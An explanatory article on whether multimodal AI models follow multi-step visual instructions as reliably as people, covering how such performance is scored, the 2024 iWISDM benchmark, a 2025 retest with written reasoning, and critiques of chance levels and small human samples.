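# Whether multimodal AI models follow multi-step visual instructions as reliably as people

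## What counts as following a visual instruction, and how it is scored

Multimodal models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are language models that take images or video as well as text. People use them to answer questions about photographs and documents, and increasingly to carry out instructions whose correct outcome depends on what a series of pictures shows, such as checking a repair against its diagram. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether the models do this as reliably as people. In *iWISDM*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2024) presented what they believed to be the first benchmark to measure this directly.

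IKEA's flat-pack furniture manuals contain no words, and neighbouring steps often show the same parts at different stages of assembly. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) built a test from such manuals in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*. In their example, one step shows a leg next to the seat, and the next shows the same leg screwed into place. If someone points a camera at a half-built chair and asks "Which step am I on?", the correct answer depends on whether the leg is fastened. An assistant that recognises the leg and the seat and describes both fluently may still name the wrong step.

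Following a visual instruction means doing what it says, in the order and under the conditions it states, as well as describing the image accurately. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a busy street and a request to describe only what the pedestrians are doing, leaving out vehicles and buildings. A reply breaks this instruction if it mentions a parked car, even correctly, or if it describes a pedestrian who isn't there.

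### How a model turns pictures into answers

A language model processes its input as tokens, small units that are often pieces of words. Software must convert images into tokens too. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report on one of its models, describes this conversion. The system splits an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels each, and a separate network, the encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers. The system then merges the patches in blocks of four, which leaves 256 visual tokens, and converts these into the numerical format that the language model uses for words. The language model takes in the visual and word tokens as one sequence and produces text.

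Other companies' models also use patches, but of different sizes. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image takes up 1,296 tokens. Many OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Both companies' systems shrink images that exceed certain limits, so fine print or a small screw can disappear before the model processes the image.

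A model that acts on a computer also produces text, but the text contains commands. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) formalises a set-up in which the model receives a screenshot and issues a command to click somewhere or type something. Ordinary software executes the command, and the model receives a screenshot of the changed screen.

### Four sources of failure

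To answer a multi-step visual instruction correctly, a model has to read the instruction as its author meant it, see the features that matter, remember them until they are needed, and apply the rule's steps in the right order.

These terms are shorthand for operations on tokens, and "memory" is the least precise. A person shown pictures one after another can no longer see the earlier ones, but a model usually still has them in its input. Anthropic explains, for instance, that every earlier image in a conversation with Claude stays in the input. A memory failure then means that the model uses the wrong picture, or none, although the right one is still available. In long runs, software may also cut or summarise earlier input to save space. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failing to use evidence from losing it.

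An invented trial shows why the four are hard to tell apart. A trial is one run of a task, with its pictures, instruction and correct answer, and a frame is one picture in the sequence. Frame 1 shows a red car, frame 2 shows a chair on the left, and frame 3 shows a green car on the right. The instruction is: "If the objects in frames 1 and 3 belong to the same category, name the side the object in frame 2 is on; otherwise, name the side the object in frame 3 is on." Frames 1 and 3 both show cars, so the correct answer is "left".

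Four different failures can lead a model to the same wrong answer, "right". If the model takes "category" to mean colour, it compares red with green and finds a mismatch, which is a failure of reading. If it mistakes the red car for a boat, it also finds a mismatch, but through a failure of perception. If it loses track of which object came first and compares frame 3 with frame 2, it compares a car with a chair, which is a failure of memory. Finally, it may establish that both objects are cars but still carry out the "otherwise" half of the rule, which is a failure to apply the rule.

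Correct answers are also hard to interpret. With only two sides to choose from, a guess is right half the time. Errors can also cancel out. A model that mistakes the car for a boat and then swaps the two halves of the rule will still give the correct answer, "left".

Researchers classify failures in slightly different ways. *Seeing is not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two categories. In a perceptual failure, the evidence that the model extracts from the image lacks what the decision requires. In a process failure, the model has the evidence but doesn't give the answer that a correct procedure would derive from it. In the paper's example, a model is shown a picture of several cars in different colours and asked "What color is the car?" If it lists every car correctly and then names a single colour, it has committed a process failure, because it should have answered with a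 list or asked for clarification.

*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) splits the process side further, into thinking about the evidence and using it. A model fails at use when it bases its answer on what such pictures usually show instead of on what it has located in this one. For example, a model might draw a box around each of five legs on a doctored picture of a pig and still answer "four". In the fourfold division, this is a failure to apply the rule, because the instruction was to count what is in the picture.

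### What control tasks add

A control task keeps only one or two of these demands. The simplest kind shows one picture and asks one question, such as what kind of object is in frame 1. If the model gets that wrong, its errors on the full trial are weak evidence about how well it grasps rules. If it names cars and chairs reliably, poor recognition is a less likely explanation for those errors. It is still possible, because a model may recognise a car on its own but confuse it with something else in a sequence of ten frames.

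Other controls isolate other skills. Ding and colleagues ask the same question with a written description in place of the image, which tests reasoning without vision. Liu and colleagues' furniture test includes a video-only task (deciding whether two clips show the same step) and a diagram-only task (putting three steps in order). A model that passes both but cannot match video to diagram has trouble with the matching. He and colleagues compare a model's answers with and without the image. If the image doesn't improve the answers, the model may have been relying on what such scenes usually contain.

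A single picture can't reveal that a model has misread an instruction, so the experimenter looks for a pattern of errors across many trials. A model that reads "category" as "colour" will go wrong mainly on trials where the two criteria give different answers, while a model that guesses will make errors on all kinds of trials. The same method can reveal rule drift, in which a model answers by a simpler rule than the one in the instruction. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) notes that a low score on a working memory test may reflect a misunderstood task rather than limited capacity.

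Control tasks add their own demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, draw on research showing that young children may know something but fail a test of it because the test is awkward. They treat a model's performance as a product of what it knows and how well it can interpret and carry out the particular test. If a control allowed free description but the main task required a one-word answer, the comparison would mix up recognition with answer format. A fair comparison keeps such conditions equal, including whether the model may work through a problem in text before it answers.

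### Chance level, strict and partial scores, human baselines

Chance level is the score expected from guessing randomly among the allowed answers. It is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 25% for questions with four options, so a score of 60% is 10 points above chance in the first format and 35 points above it in the second. If the answer key is uneven, a model can beat chance by always giving the most common answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' yes-or-no tasks, "no" is correct 53% of the time, so a model that always answered "no" would score 53%. Chance level is much lower when a trial requires several answers and all must be right. Random guessing gets ten yes-or-no answers in a row right about once in a thousand attempts.

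A partial score is the share of individual requirements that a model meets, counted across all tasks. A strict score is the share of tasks in which it meets every requirement. If 100 tasks have five requirements each and a model misses one requirement in each of 50 tasks, it meets 450 of 500 requirements, so its partial score is 90% and its strict score is 50%. If the same 50 misses all fell in ten tasks, the strict score would also be 90%. The better measure depends on the task, since a photo caption with nine of ten details right is still useful, but a bookcase built with one of ten steps wrong may not stand.

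The human baseline is the score of people who did the same task or a closely similar one. It depends on who they were and what they had to do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited, and to disclose any important differences between the human and AI tests. These differences can favor either side. For example, people may get context that the model doesn't, which makes their task easier. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls for "species-fair comparisons", a term from animal research, in which both sides face similar incidental demands.

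### How errors add up over many steps

Small error rates per step compound over long instructions. If a model gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 98% per step, it would get all ten steps of a ten-step instruction right about 82% of the time, and at 90% per step, about 35% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also uses the formula in reverse to find the length of task that a model completes with a given probability *s*, which is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time can attempt a task of about 34 steps, and raising that accuracy to 99% doubles the length to about 69.

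Sinha and colleagues state that the calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that steps do not influence each other, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Real runs can violate all three assumptions, with a large effect on how many trials the model completes. A model that gets 90% of steps right in ten-step trials completes about 35% of the trials if its errors are independent. It completes none if it makes exactly one mistake in every trial. If it gets every step wrong in one trial out of ten and every step right in the rest, perhaps because it cannot read a few of the pictures, it completes 90%.

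Correcting errors also changes the calculation. Wang and colleagues, who call *p*<sup>*n*</sup> only a baseline, work through a model with invented parameters. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of turning into irreversible failure. Without correction, about one run in ten avoids irreversible failure for 100 steps. If the system has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about six in ten do. Someone assembling a chair who notices a backwards panel and turns it round is making this kind of repair, and a strict score that looks only at the finished chair would count the attempt as a success.

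### Success on all of *k* repeats

Two systems can have the same average score but fail in different ways. If both score 80% on a set of 100 tasks, System A might fail the same 20 tasks every time, while System B fails each task one time in five, at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish such cases. Users can learn which tasks not to give System A, but System B may fail any task, even one it has completed before.

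Consistency is how often a system succeeds again when the same task is repeated. The usual measure is pass^*k*, the chance of succeeding in all *k* attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in work such as customer service, proposed it as a counterpart to pass@*k*, the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
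| Success on all of 5 repeats | 80% | 33% |
| Success at least once in 5 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

System B scores far higher than System A on success at least once and far lower on success every time. Success at least once is the right measure when someone can check the results and keep the best, as a programmer can by running tests on code, but tasks without that option, such as sending a payment, call for success every time. The last row uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues, which averages (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. A system that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds, so the formula measures predictability and has to be reported with accuracy.

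Experimenters estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of runs. If a system succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With four successes in five runs and *k* = 2, six of the ten possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate is 0.6. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also sort tasks into those that a system solves on every run, on only some runs and on none. After a single run, Systems A and B would have similar results. With more runs, each of System A's tasks would still be solved either every time or never, while System B's would move into the group solved only some of the time.

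## The 2024 iWISDM experiment on rules about sequences of pictures

iWISDM, short for "instructed-Virtual VISual Decision Making", is a program that generates trials much like the invented one about the cars and the chair. Lei and colleagues, at McGill University in Montreal, wrote it to measure how precisely models follow instructions. Their opening illustration is making coffee, which they break down into subtasks such as fetching the ground coffee and brewing it, each a chain of small checks on what an object is and where it is. The generator drops the kitchen and keeps the chain of checks. Because the program constructs every trial itself, it also knows every answer, so nobody has to label trials by hand.

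The pictures are computer renderings of objects from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. The objects come from eight categories (benches, boats, cars, chairs, couches, lighting, planes and tables), with eight objects in each. In the 2024 test, each frame was either blank or showed one object from a random angle in one of four positions (top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right).

### A task as a graph of operators

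Each task starts as a graph, a diagram of small operations in which the output of one becomes the input of another. Lei and colleagues call these operations operators and took the core set from COG, a 2018 dataset by Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues for testing visual reasoning with memory. The main ones are:

- **Select** picks out an object by when it appears, where it is in the frame and what it is.
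- **Get** reads one property of that object: its category, its location or its identity (which particular chair, for instance).
- **IsSame** and **NotSame** compare two values and return true or false. One of the values can be fixed, such as "top left".
- **And** and **Or** combine two true-or-false results.
- **Switch** is an if-then-else. It takes a true-or-false result and selects one of two subtasks.

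One of the paper's low-complexity trials shows objects 1 and 2, then a blank "delay" frame, then objects 3 and 4. The first half of its rule reads "location of object 3 equals location of object 2". The second half, joined by "or", compares objects 1 and 4 in the same way. The graph for this short rule has eleven operators in four layers: an Or at the top, then two IsSame operators, then four Get operators, and finally four Select operators, one for each object.

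Researchers can build such graphs by hand or have the program generate them. For automatic generation, they set the maximum depth, the maximum numbers of operators and Switches, and the kinds of operator allowed. The program starts at the top of the graph and chooses each operator at random from those that may follow the one above. Near the maximum depth, it chooses only operators that let the branch end quickly. Below an And, for example, it then allows only IsSame and NotSame.

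### Working backward from the answer

The program chooses the answer first and then finds pictures that produce it. Suppose it picks "true" for the example. The Or at the top is true if at least one IsSame comparison below it is true, so the program might make the first comparison false and the second true. Objects 2 and 3 must then be in different places, say top right and top left, and objects 1 and 4 must share a location, say bottom left. The program passes these locations down to the Select operators and fills in at random whatever the rule leaves open, such as whether object 2 is a boat or a table.

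Someone solving the finished trial works through the same steps in reverse. Object 3 is at the top left and object 2 is at the top right, so the first comparison is false. Objects 1 and 4 are both at the bottom left, so the second is true. Only one comparison has to be true for "or", so the answer is "true". If object 4 had been at the bottom right, both comparisons would have been false and the answer would have been "false".

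The backward method keeps the correct answers balanced. If the program placed objects at random, two of them would share a position a quarter of the time. A rule that joined two such comparisons with "and" would be true in one trial in sixteen, and a model that always answered "false" would score 94%. When the program draws "true" and "false" equally often, the same model scores 50%.

Some shortcuts still score well despite the balancing. For example, a model could check only the first comparison in an "or" rule. It would be right whenever the correct answer is "false", because both comparisons fail. When the correct answer is "true", the first comparison may hold, or the second, or both. If those three cases are equally common, the model would be right in two of the three. Its overall score would be 83%, although it never carries out the whole instruction. An accuracy score alone would not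 reveal this kind of rule drift.

Once the values are set, the program renders the frames and writes the instruction. Each operator has a text fragment with gaps, which are filled by the fragments of the operators below it. The resulting instruction is stiff but usually clear. It first lists what will appear ("observe object 1, observe object 2, delay") and then states the rule.

The generator can also combine several tasks in one sequence, with answers required at different frames. It then makes a second pass, forward through the frames, to find contradictions. If one task requires a desk in frame 4 and another requires a plane there, the program changes the second task's requirement to a desk and adjusts whatever depends on it. The trials in the 2024 test were simpler, with one question and one answer each. They tested whether a model could reason through several steps to reach one answer,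 not whether it could carry out a series of actions.

### Three levels of difficulty

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| "And" or "or" operators | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| If-then-else operators | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Possible answers | true, false | true, false | true, false, a position or a category |

These are the settings that Lei and colleagues list, although their own low-level example has five frames.

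The main addition at the medium level is the if-then-else. The paper's example shows eight objects and no blank frames. If object 7 is in the same place as object 2, or object 8 is in the same place as object 4, the model must judge whether objects 3 and 1 share a location. Otherwise it must judge whether objects 6 and 5 do. With invented positions, the trial might look like this:

| Object | Position |
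|---|---|
| 1 | top left |
| 2 | bottom right |
| 3 | top left |
| 4 | bottom left |
| 5 | top right |
| 6 | bottom right |
| 7 | top right |
| 8 | bottom left |

Objects 7 and 2 are in different places, but objects 8 and 4 are both at the bottom left, so the condition holds and the "then" half of the rule applies. That half compares objects 3 and 1, which are both at the top left, so the answer is "true". A model that made every comparison correctly but followed the "else" half would compare objects 6 and 5, which are in different places, and answer "false".

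The low-level rule needs at most two comparisons, and this one needs at most three. The larger change is that the result of one step now determines which pictures matter for the next. Objects 5 and 6 don't affect the answer here, but nobody can know this before working out the condition.

A model can score well on such trials without working out whether the condition is true. Suppose the condition is true half the time, and the "then" and "else" parts of the rule each come out true half the time. A model that always followed the "then" part would be right on every trial where the condition held and, by luck, on half of the others, for a score of 75% overall.

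The answer to a high-level rule can be a property, such as a location, as well as "true" or "false". In the paper's example, the "then" half is a true-or-false question about two pairs of values, while the "else" half is a question about where object 1 is. Some errors are easier to diagnose when the two halves have different kinds of answers. If the condition fails and the correct answer is "bottom left", a model that replies "true" has probably followed the wrong half of the rule. If it replies "top left", it has more likely chosen the right half and misjudged the position, or looked at the wrong object.

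### The models and the six people

Between 24 January and 5 April 2024, Lei and colleagues tested three commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini-Pro-1.0 and Anthropic's Claude-3) and two open-source models (InternLM-XComposer2 and MMICL). They could not test many popular open-source models of the time, including LLaVA-1.5, because those models accepted too few images at once. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results describe models from early 2024, not current ones.

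Six people answered a total of 150 randomly selected trials from the three levels. Their accuracy ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across the levels. Among the models, GPT-4V generally did best, with its clearest lead at the low and high levels, and MMICL did worst. All the models were less accurate than the people, and the differences between models were marginal compared with that gap. Lei and colleagues present the model scores only as graphs, so the exact gap in percentage points is not published.

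The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the rules became more complex, but only GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-1.0 showed a clear decline. The lack of a clear decline in the other models isn't evidence that they could follow the rules, because a model that guessed on every trial would also do equally well at the low and medium levels, which both have two possible answers.

The paper reports the human scores to two decimal places, but they are less precise than that. If each level had 50 trials and one person answered each trial, a score of 0.78 would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 0.65 and 0.87. The paper gives the number of people but does not explain how the researchers recruited them. The sample shows that people can do these tasks well, but it is too small to establish how well people in general do them.

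The wording of the main claim also differs between versions of the paper. The abstract of Lei and colleagues' June 2024 preprint describes a large gap between the models' ability to follow instructions precisely and "that of humans". The abstract in the conference proceedings, published in 2025, ends with "a large gap in these models' ability to precisely follow instructions", and the abstract of the 2024 workshop version ends the same way. Without the comparison to humans, the claim is about the gap between the models' answers and the correct ones, so it no longer depends on results from six people.

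### What made the trials harder

The researchers tested the effect of delays with delayed match-to-sample, a classic task in which someone sees one object and, after a pause, judges whether a second one matches it. The trials differed only in the number of blank frames. Adding one or several had little effect on GPT-4V, InternLM-XComposer2 or MMICL.

This result is weak evidence of good memory because the first picture stays in the model's input throughout, but it does show that a few empty pictures did not disrupt a single comparison. A more demanding test would fill the delay with other objects that the model has to ignore. The generator can add these distractors, but the prompts for the 2024 test describe frames with at most one object and blank delays.

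Rules about location were the hardest for almost all models at almost all levels. Lei and colleagues note that GPT-4V had also often misjudged where objects were in an image in earlier tests.

The iWISDM paper also counted the operators in each rule for the two open-source models. Accuracy generally fell as the number of comparisons, "ands", "ors" or if-then-elses rose. This fits the idea that models struggle to carry out longer rules, but other features of the trials change along with the count. Across the three levels, for instance, if-then-elses appear only in medium- and high-level trials, which also tend to have more frames, and high-level trials may require a different kind of answer. A cleaner test would hold the frames and the possible answers constant and vary only the rule.

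The number of objects had a less consistent effect. Having more objects was associated with lower accuracy at the low level, as the researchers expected, but with higher accuracy at the medium and high levels. If the number of pictures were the main difficulty, accuracy should have fallen at all three levels. Differences between the rules may complicate this result, because a rule comparing two objects needs more pictures than a rule comparing one object with a fixed value such as "top left", so trials with more objects also contain different kinds of comparison.

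At the high level, the two open-source models did significantly worse when the answer was a position or a category than when it was "true" or "false". Part of that drop would occur even if the models understood both kinds of question equally well, because guesses are more often right when there are fewer possible answers. A model that worked out the answer on 20% of trials and otherwise guessed among answers of the right kind would score 60% on true-or-false questions, 40% on questions with four positions and 30% on questions with eight categories. The scores would show that naming a property is harder in itself only if they differed by more than guessing can explain.

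### Whether the models could see the objects

Lei and colleagues conclude that the gap is "unlikely due to insufficient feature understanding", meaning that the models probably recognised the objects well enough. Because models learn mostly from natural images and might have failed to recognise computer renderings, the researchers added control tasks with a single picture and a true-or-false question, such as whether the object is a plane. The models scored high on single-picture questions about category but did poorly on category rules that involved several pictures.

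A rough calculation supports this argument for categories. Suppose a model names the category correctly in 80% of pictures and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other seven categories. It would score about 89% on balanced questions of the form "is this a plane?", because many of its mistakes, such as calling a boat a bench, do not change the answer. If it then made no mistakes in applying low-level rules like the one above, but about category, it would score about 82% on them, again assuming that the three ways for an "or" to be true are equally common. Recognition errors at that rate would therefore account for a drop of only about seven points. If a model does well on single pictures but falls far below 80% on the rules, something besides ordinary recognition errors must be involved.

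Location is different because there are only four positions, so two misjudged objects are more likely to seem to match by accident. A model that placed objects correctly 60% of the time would score about 73% on balanced single-picture questions about location. On low-level location rules it would score about 61%, even if it applied the rules without error. That score would look like a failure to follow the instruction, although it came from misjudging where the objects were.

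These percentages are invented, but they show why the high category scores cannot answer the question for location, where almost all models had the most trouble. Lei and colleagues report two patterns, the decline with complexity and "diminished spatial recognition ability". Their inference is sound for category rules but too broad for the whole gap.

Even on category rules, a model that recognises objects well could fail for more than one reason, because it also has to match each object number to the right picture. Blank frames aren't numbered, so in the low-level example object 3 appears in the fourth frame. A model that counted every frame would look for object 3 in the blank third frame. It could recognise every object and understand the rule, yet compare the wrong things, which is a memory failure in the sense used earlier. Single-picture controls can't detect this mistake, and the delay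 trials are poorly suited to it because they have only one object before the pause and one after, which leaves little to mix up. A better control would be to ask the model to name object 3 in a full sequence, without any rule.

### Answers of five to eight tokens

The researchers capped each model's output at five to eight tokens, depending on the kind of answer required, and instructed the models in the prompts to reply only with one of the allowed answers. The models could therefore answer "true" or "bottom right" but could not work through the problem in writing first.

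In the medium-level example, a model allowed a longer answer could write down where each object is, note that the second comparison holds, and then turn to objects 3 and 1, using each written result in the next step. Under the limit, it had to get from eight pictures to the answer without writing down any intermediate result. A person who answers with one word can still work through the comparisons silently, one at a time, and can point at the pictures while doing so.

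The limit could cause some of the same failures as a poor grasp of rules. Accuracy would fall most on long rules, because they have the most intermediate results to keep track of, and a model could do well on single pictures while failing on sequences. The decline with more operators therefore fits both explanations. Telling them apart requires giving the same models the same trials with and without room to reason. The 2024 experiment did not make this comparison, though Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, later gave newer models tasks from the same generator and encouraged them to reason in writing.

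A short limit also penalises wordy models. A model that began its reply with "The correct answer to this task is" could hit the limit before giving its answer. It would have failed to follow the format instruction, but that failure would not be evidence of how it handled the pictures.

The appendix points to another problem, which concerns only the high level. The prompt printed there for GPT-4V, Claude-3 and Gemini-Pro contains three solved examples, and two of the solutions do not fit their questions. One question is whether object 1 is somewhere other than the bottom left, but the stated answer is "bottom right" and the explanation refers to object 2. Another is whether two objects belong to the same category, but the stated answer is "lighting". Both answers should be "true" or "false". The actual trial printed below the examples includes a question about an object 4 that is missing from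 its list of frames.

These may be errors made in copying the prompt into the appendix. But if the models received the prompt as printed, the examples taught them to name a property when the question called for "true" or "false", and the high level is partly a test of whether models can tell those two kinds of question apart. The prompt for the low and medium levels is unaffected, because its printed examples are correct. The finding about answers other than "true" or "false" is also unaffected, because it came from the two open-source models, whose printed prompts contain no solved examples.

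### What the people had in front of them

The six people saw the trials in much the same form as the models, with a general description of the task and the pictures displayed alongside the instruction. Because all the pictures stayed visible, the people could look back at object 2 while comparing it with object 3, and a delay was only an empty picture in the row. In the psychology experiments that inspired many of iWISDM's tasks, such as delayed match-to-sample, the first object disappears before the second appears, so the participant has to remember it.

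In this respect the comparison was fair, because the models also had every picture available when they answered. The human scores measure how well six people could read a rule, find the right pictures and apply the rule to them. They give little indication of how well those people would do if the pictures appeared one at a time, as happens when someone watches a repair or follows a video. Having to remember the pictures would probably have lowered people's scores and narrowed the gap, even though the models would have been no better at the task.

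People got as many as 22% of answers wrong at one level even with the pictures in view, so forgetting is an unlikely reason. They may have misread the stiff wording, lost their place in a long condition or answered too quickly, all of which can also happen with instructions outside the laboratory. A model could therefore match people on these tasks without following every rule correctly.

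## The 2025 retest with written reasoning allowed

The 2024 experiment limited replies to a few tokens, so the models could not write out any reasoning before they answered. Weng and colleagues, two of whom had worked on iWISDM, lifted that limit a year later. They built 22 tasks with the same generator, gave them to newer models and suggested in the prompt that the models reason in writing. A separate language model then extracted the final answer from each reply, so models no longer lost points for wordiness.

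The strongest model tested was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The others were GPT-4o mini, four open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the values that training adjusts, whose number is a rough measure of model size), and a 72-billion-parameter version of one of those four, Qwen2.5-VL.

### Sixteen simple tasks and six combined ones

Sixteen of the tasks each concentrate on one skill. Weng and colleagues call them PAM, for perception, attention and memory:

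- Perception tasks ask what or where an object is, or whether two objects in different frames match.
- Attention tasks show several objects in one frame and single one out by its position ("the object at the top right") or its category ("the chair"). The model has to ignore the rest.
- Memory tasks put blank frames, or frames with irrelevant objects, between an object and the question about it.

Each kind comes in a version that asks for a property of one object and a version that compares two objects.

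The remaining six tasks, called CVR for composite visual reasoning, combine these skills. They use the low, medium and high settings of the 2024 test, but with separate rules for category and location, so a model's performance on each can be measured. The instructions are also clearer, because the printed example gives a frame for every object ("observe object 6 in frame 7"), which removes any doubt about whether blank frames count.

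For the human baseline, eight unpaid people did five trials of each task, or 40 trials per task and 880 in all. They got at least 90% right on each of the sixteen simple tasks. GPT-4o came close on some of these, such as memory for categories, where it scored 91.5% and people scored 96.9%. Its largest shortfall was in spatial attention, where the instruction specifies the object by its position. It scored 75.9% on this task, and people scored 98.8%.

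The 2025 retest put irrelevant objects in the gap instead of the blank frames used in 2024. GPT-4o correctly judged whether two locations matched in 77.6% of trials, compared with 90.0% for people and 50% for chance. Its errors probably came from using the wrong picture.

### GPT-4o against people on the combined tasks

| Rules about | Level | GPT-4o | People | Difference | 95% range of the difference |
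|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Low | 91.3% | 82.5% | +8.8 | −1.6 to +23.7 |
| Category | Medium | 96.7% | 95.0% | +1.7 | −3.9 to +13.3 |
| Category | High | 83.7% | 72.5% | +11.2 | −1.1 to +27.0 |
| Location | Low | 66.0% | 92.5% | −26.5 | −35.8 to −12.2 |
| Location | Medium | 82.7% | 70.0% | +12.7 | −1.1 to +29.0 |
| Location | High | 64.7% | 75.0% | −10.3 | −22.5 to +5.7 |

The scores come from the paper. The ranges come from a calculation explained below, and a plus sign means that GPT-4o did better.

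GPT-4o scored higher than people on four of the six tasks and lower on the other two. Its average across all six was 80.8%, compared with 81.3% for people, so the large general gap of 2024 is gone, at least for this model.

The retest does not show whether written reasoning caused the improvement, because the model and the wording of the instructions also changed, and Weng and colleagues did not run GPT-4o with and without room to reason. Smaller models did not reliably do well even when allowed to reason in writing. LLaVA-OneVision, MiniCPM-V and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored between 44% and 66% at the low and medium levels, where guessing gets 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 81.3% on low-level rules about category, but only 51.3% on rules about location at both the low and medium levels.

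Some of the small models had only part of a skill. LLaVA-OneVision named an object's location correctly 88% of the time but got only 46% of trials right when it had to compare two locations.

GPT-4o did much worse on low-level location rules than on medium-level ones, even though the low-level rules have no if-then-else. Weng and colleagues suggest that its written reasoning may be better suited to if-then-else rules, but say that someone would have to read its replies to check this.

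### Answer options that reveal which half of the rule applies

The paper gives the chance level for high-level scores as 7%, or one in fourteen, because the full list of allowed answers has fourteen entries: true, false, four positions and eight categories. But the prompts printed in the appendix end with a shorter list suited to the question, such as the four positions, so guessing succeeds more often. If half of the location trials had true-or-false answers and half had positions, the chance level would be 37.5%. The four small models scored between 20.0% and 36.3% on high-level location rules, so their scores are no evidence that they could follow these rules.

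The short list of answer options can also reveal part of the solution. In the printed example, the rule says that if objects 3 and 2 are identical, the model must answer a true-or-false question about four other objects, and otherwise it must say where object 1 is. Because the options are the four positions, a model can tell that the "otherwise" half applies without looking at objects 2 and 3, so it needs only one of the trial's nine frames to answer. The code for the captioning trials, described below, builds its list from the correct answer in the same way. If people did not see the same short list, the models had an advantage at the high level that was unrelated to following the rule. Low- and medium-level trials do not have this problem, since all their answers are true or false.

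### How much 40 human trials can show

Weng and colleagues print a ± figure beside each score and label it a standard deviation. The figures match something else, the half-width of a 95% Wilson interval, which is a common way to put a range around a percentage from a small sample. If someone gets a share *p* of *n* trials right, the ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

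On low-level category rules, people got 33 of 40 trials right. The formula gives a range from 68.0% to 91.3%, and half the width of that range is 11.6 points, the figure printed in the paper. A reader who mistakes 11.6 for a standard error will double it to get a 95% range and think the human scores are twice as uncertain as they are. GPT-4o's figures are consistent with 150 trials per task at the low and medium levels and 300 at the high level.

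GPT-4o got 137 of 150 trials (91.3%) right on the same task, for a range from 85.7% to 94.9%. This overlaps the human range, but two ranges can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to compare GPT-4o's lead with a combined margin. GPT-4o's score is 5.6 points above the bottom of its range, and the human score is 8.8 points below the top of its own, which gives a combined margin of √(5.6² + 8.8²), or 10.4 points. GPT-4o's lead is 8.8 points, so the results are compatible with people being up to 1.6 points better.

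The same calculation gives the other ranges in the table. All four of GPT-4o's leads are within sampling error, and so is the human lead on high-level location rules. Only the human lead on low-level location rules has a range that excludes zero, with a lower end of 12 points. If humans and GPT-4o were equally good at that task, a gap as large as the observed one would appear in about one in a thousand such experiments, so it is unlikely to be a chance result of making six comparisons. Weng and colleagues write that GPT-4o exceeded humans on most of these tasks. That is true of the scores in this sample, but there were too few human trials to establish it for people in general. If 150 human trials per task had produced the same percentages, GPT-4o's leads on low- and high-level category rules and medium-level location rules would all have been statistically significant.

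Even these ranges are somewhat too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that Wilson intervals assume independent trials, and five trials from one person are not independent. Someone who misreads the stiff wording of a rule may get several of the five wrong for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem for groups of related questions and recommends error bars that account for the grouping.

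A rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between those trials. With five trials each and a correlation of 0.25, the divisor is 2, so 40 trials carry as much information as 20 independent ones. The human lead on low-level location rules would then be at least 6 points instead of 12. GPT-4o's leads, already within sampling error, would become even less certain. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's trials if several of them shared a rule.

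### Replacing the pictures with descriptions

The most informative part of the study replaced the pictures with written descriptions. In one version, Weng and colleagues had a model describe each picture in a separate conversation, stating the category and location of every object, and then gave the same model the task with its own descriptions. In another, they used correct descriptions taken from the generator's records, such as "Frame 9: A planes located at the top left".

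| Task | Qwen-7B: pictures | Own descriptions | Correct descriptions | GPT-4o: pictures | Own descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, location | 44.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% | 89.0% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Spatial attention | 57.5% | 75.6% | 66.0% | 75.9% | 91.3% | 95.8% |
| Location, low | 56.0% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 66.0% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Location, medium | 49.3% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 82.7% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
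| Location, high | 29.3% | 46.7% | 61.3% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Category, low | 60.0% | 62.7% | 61.3% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 100% |
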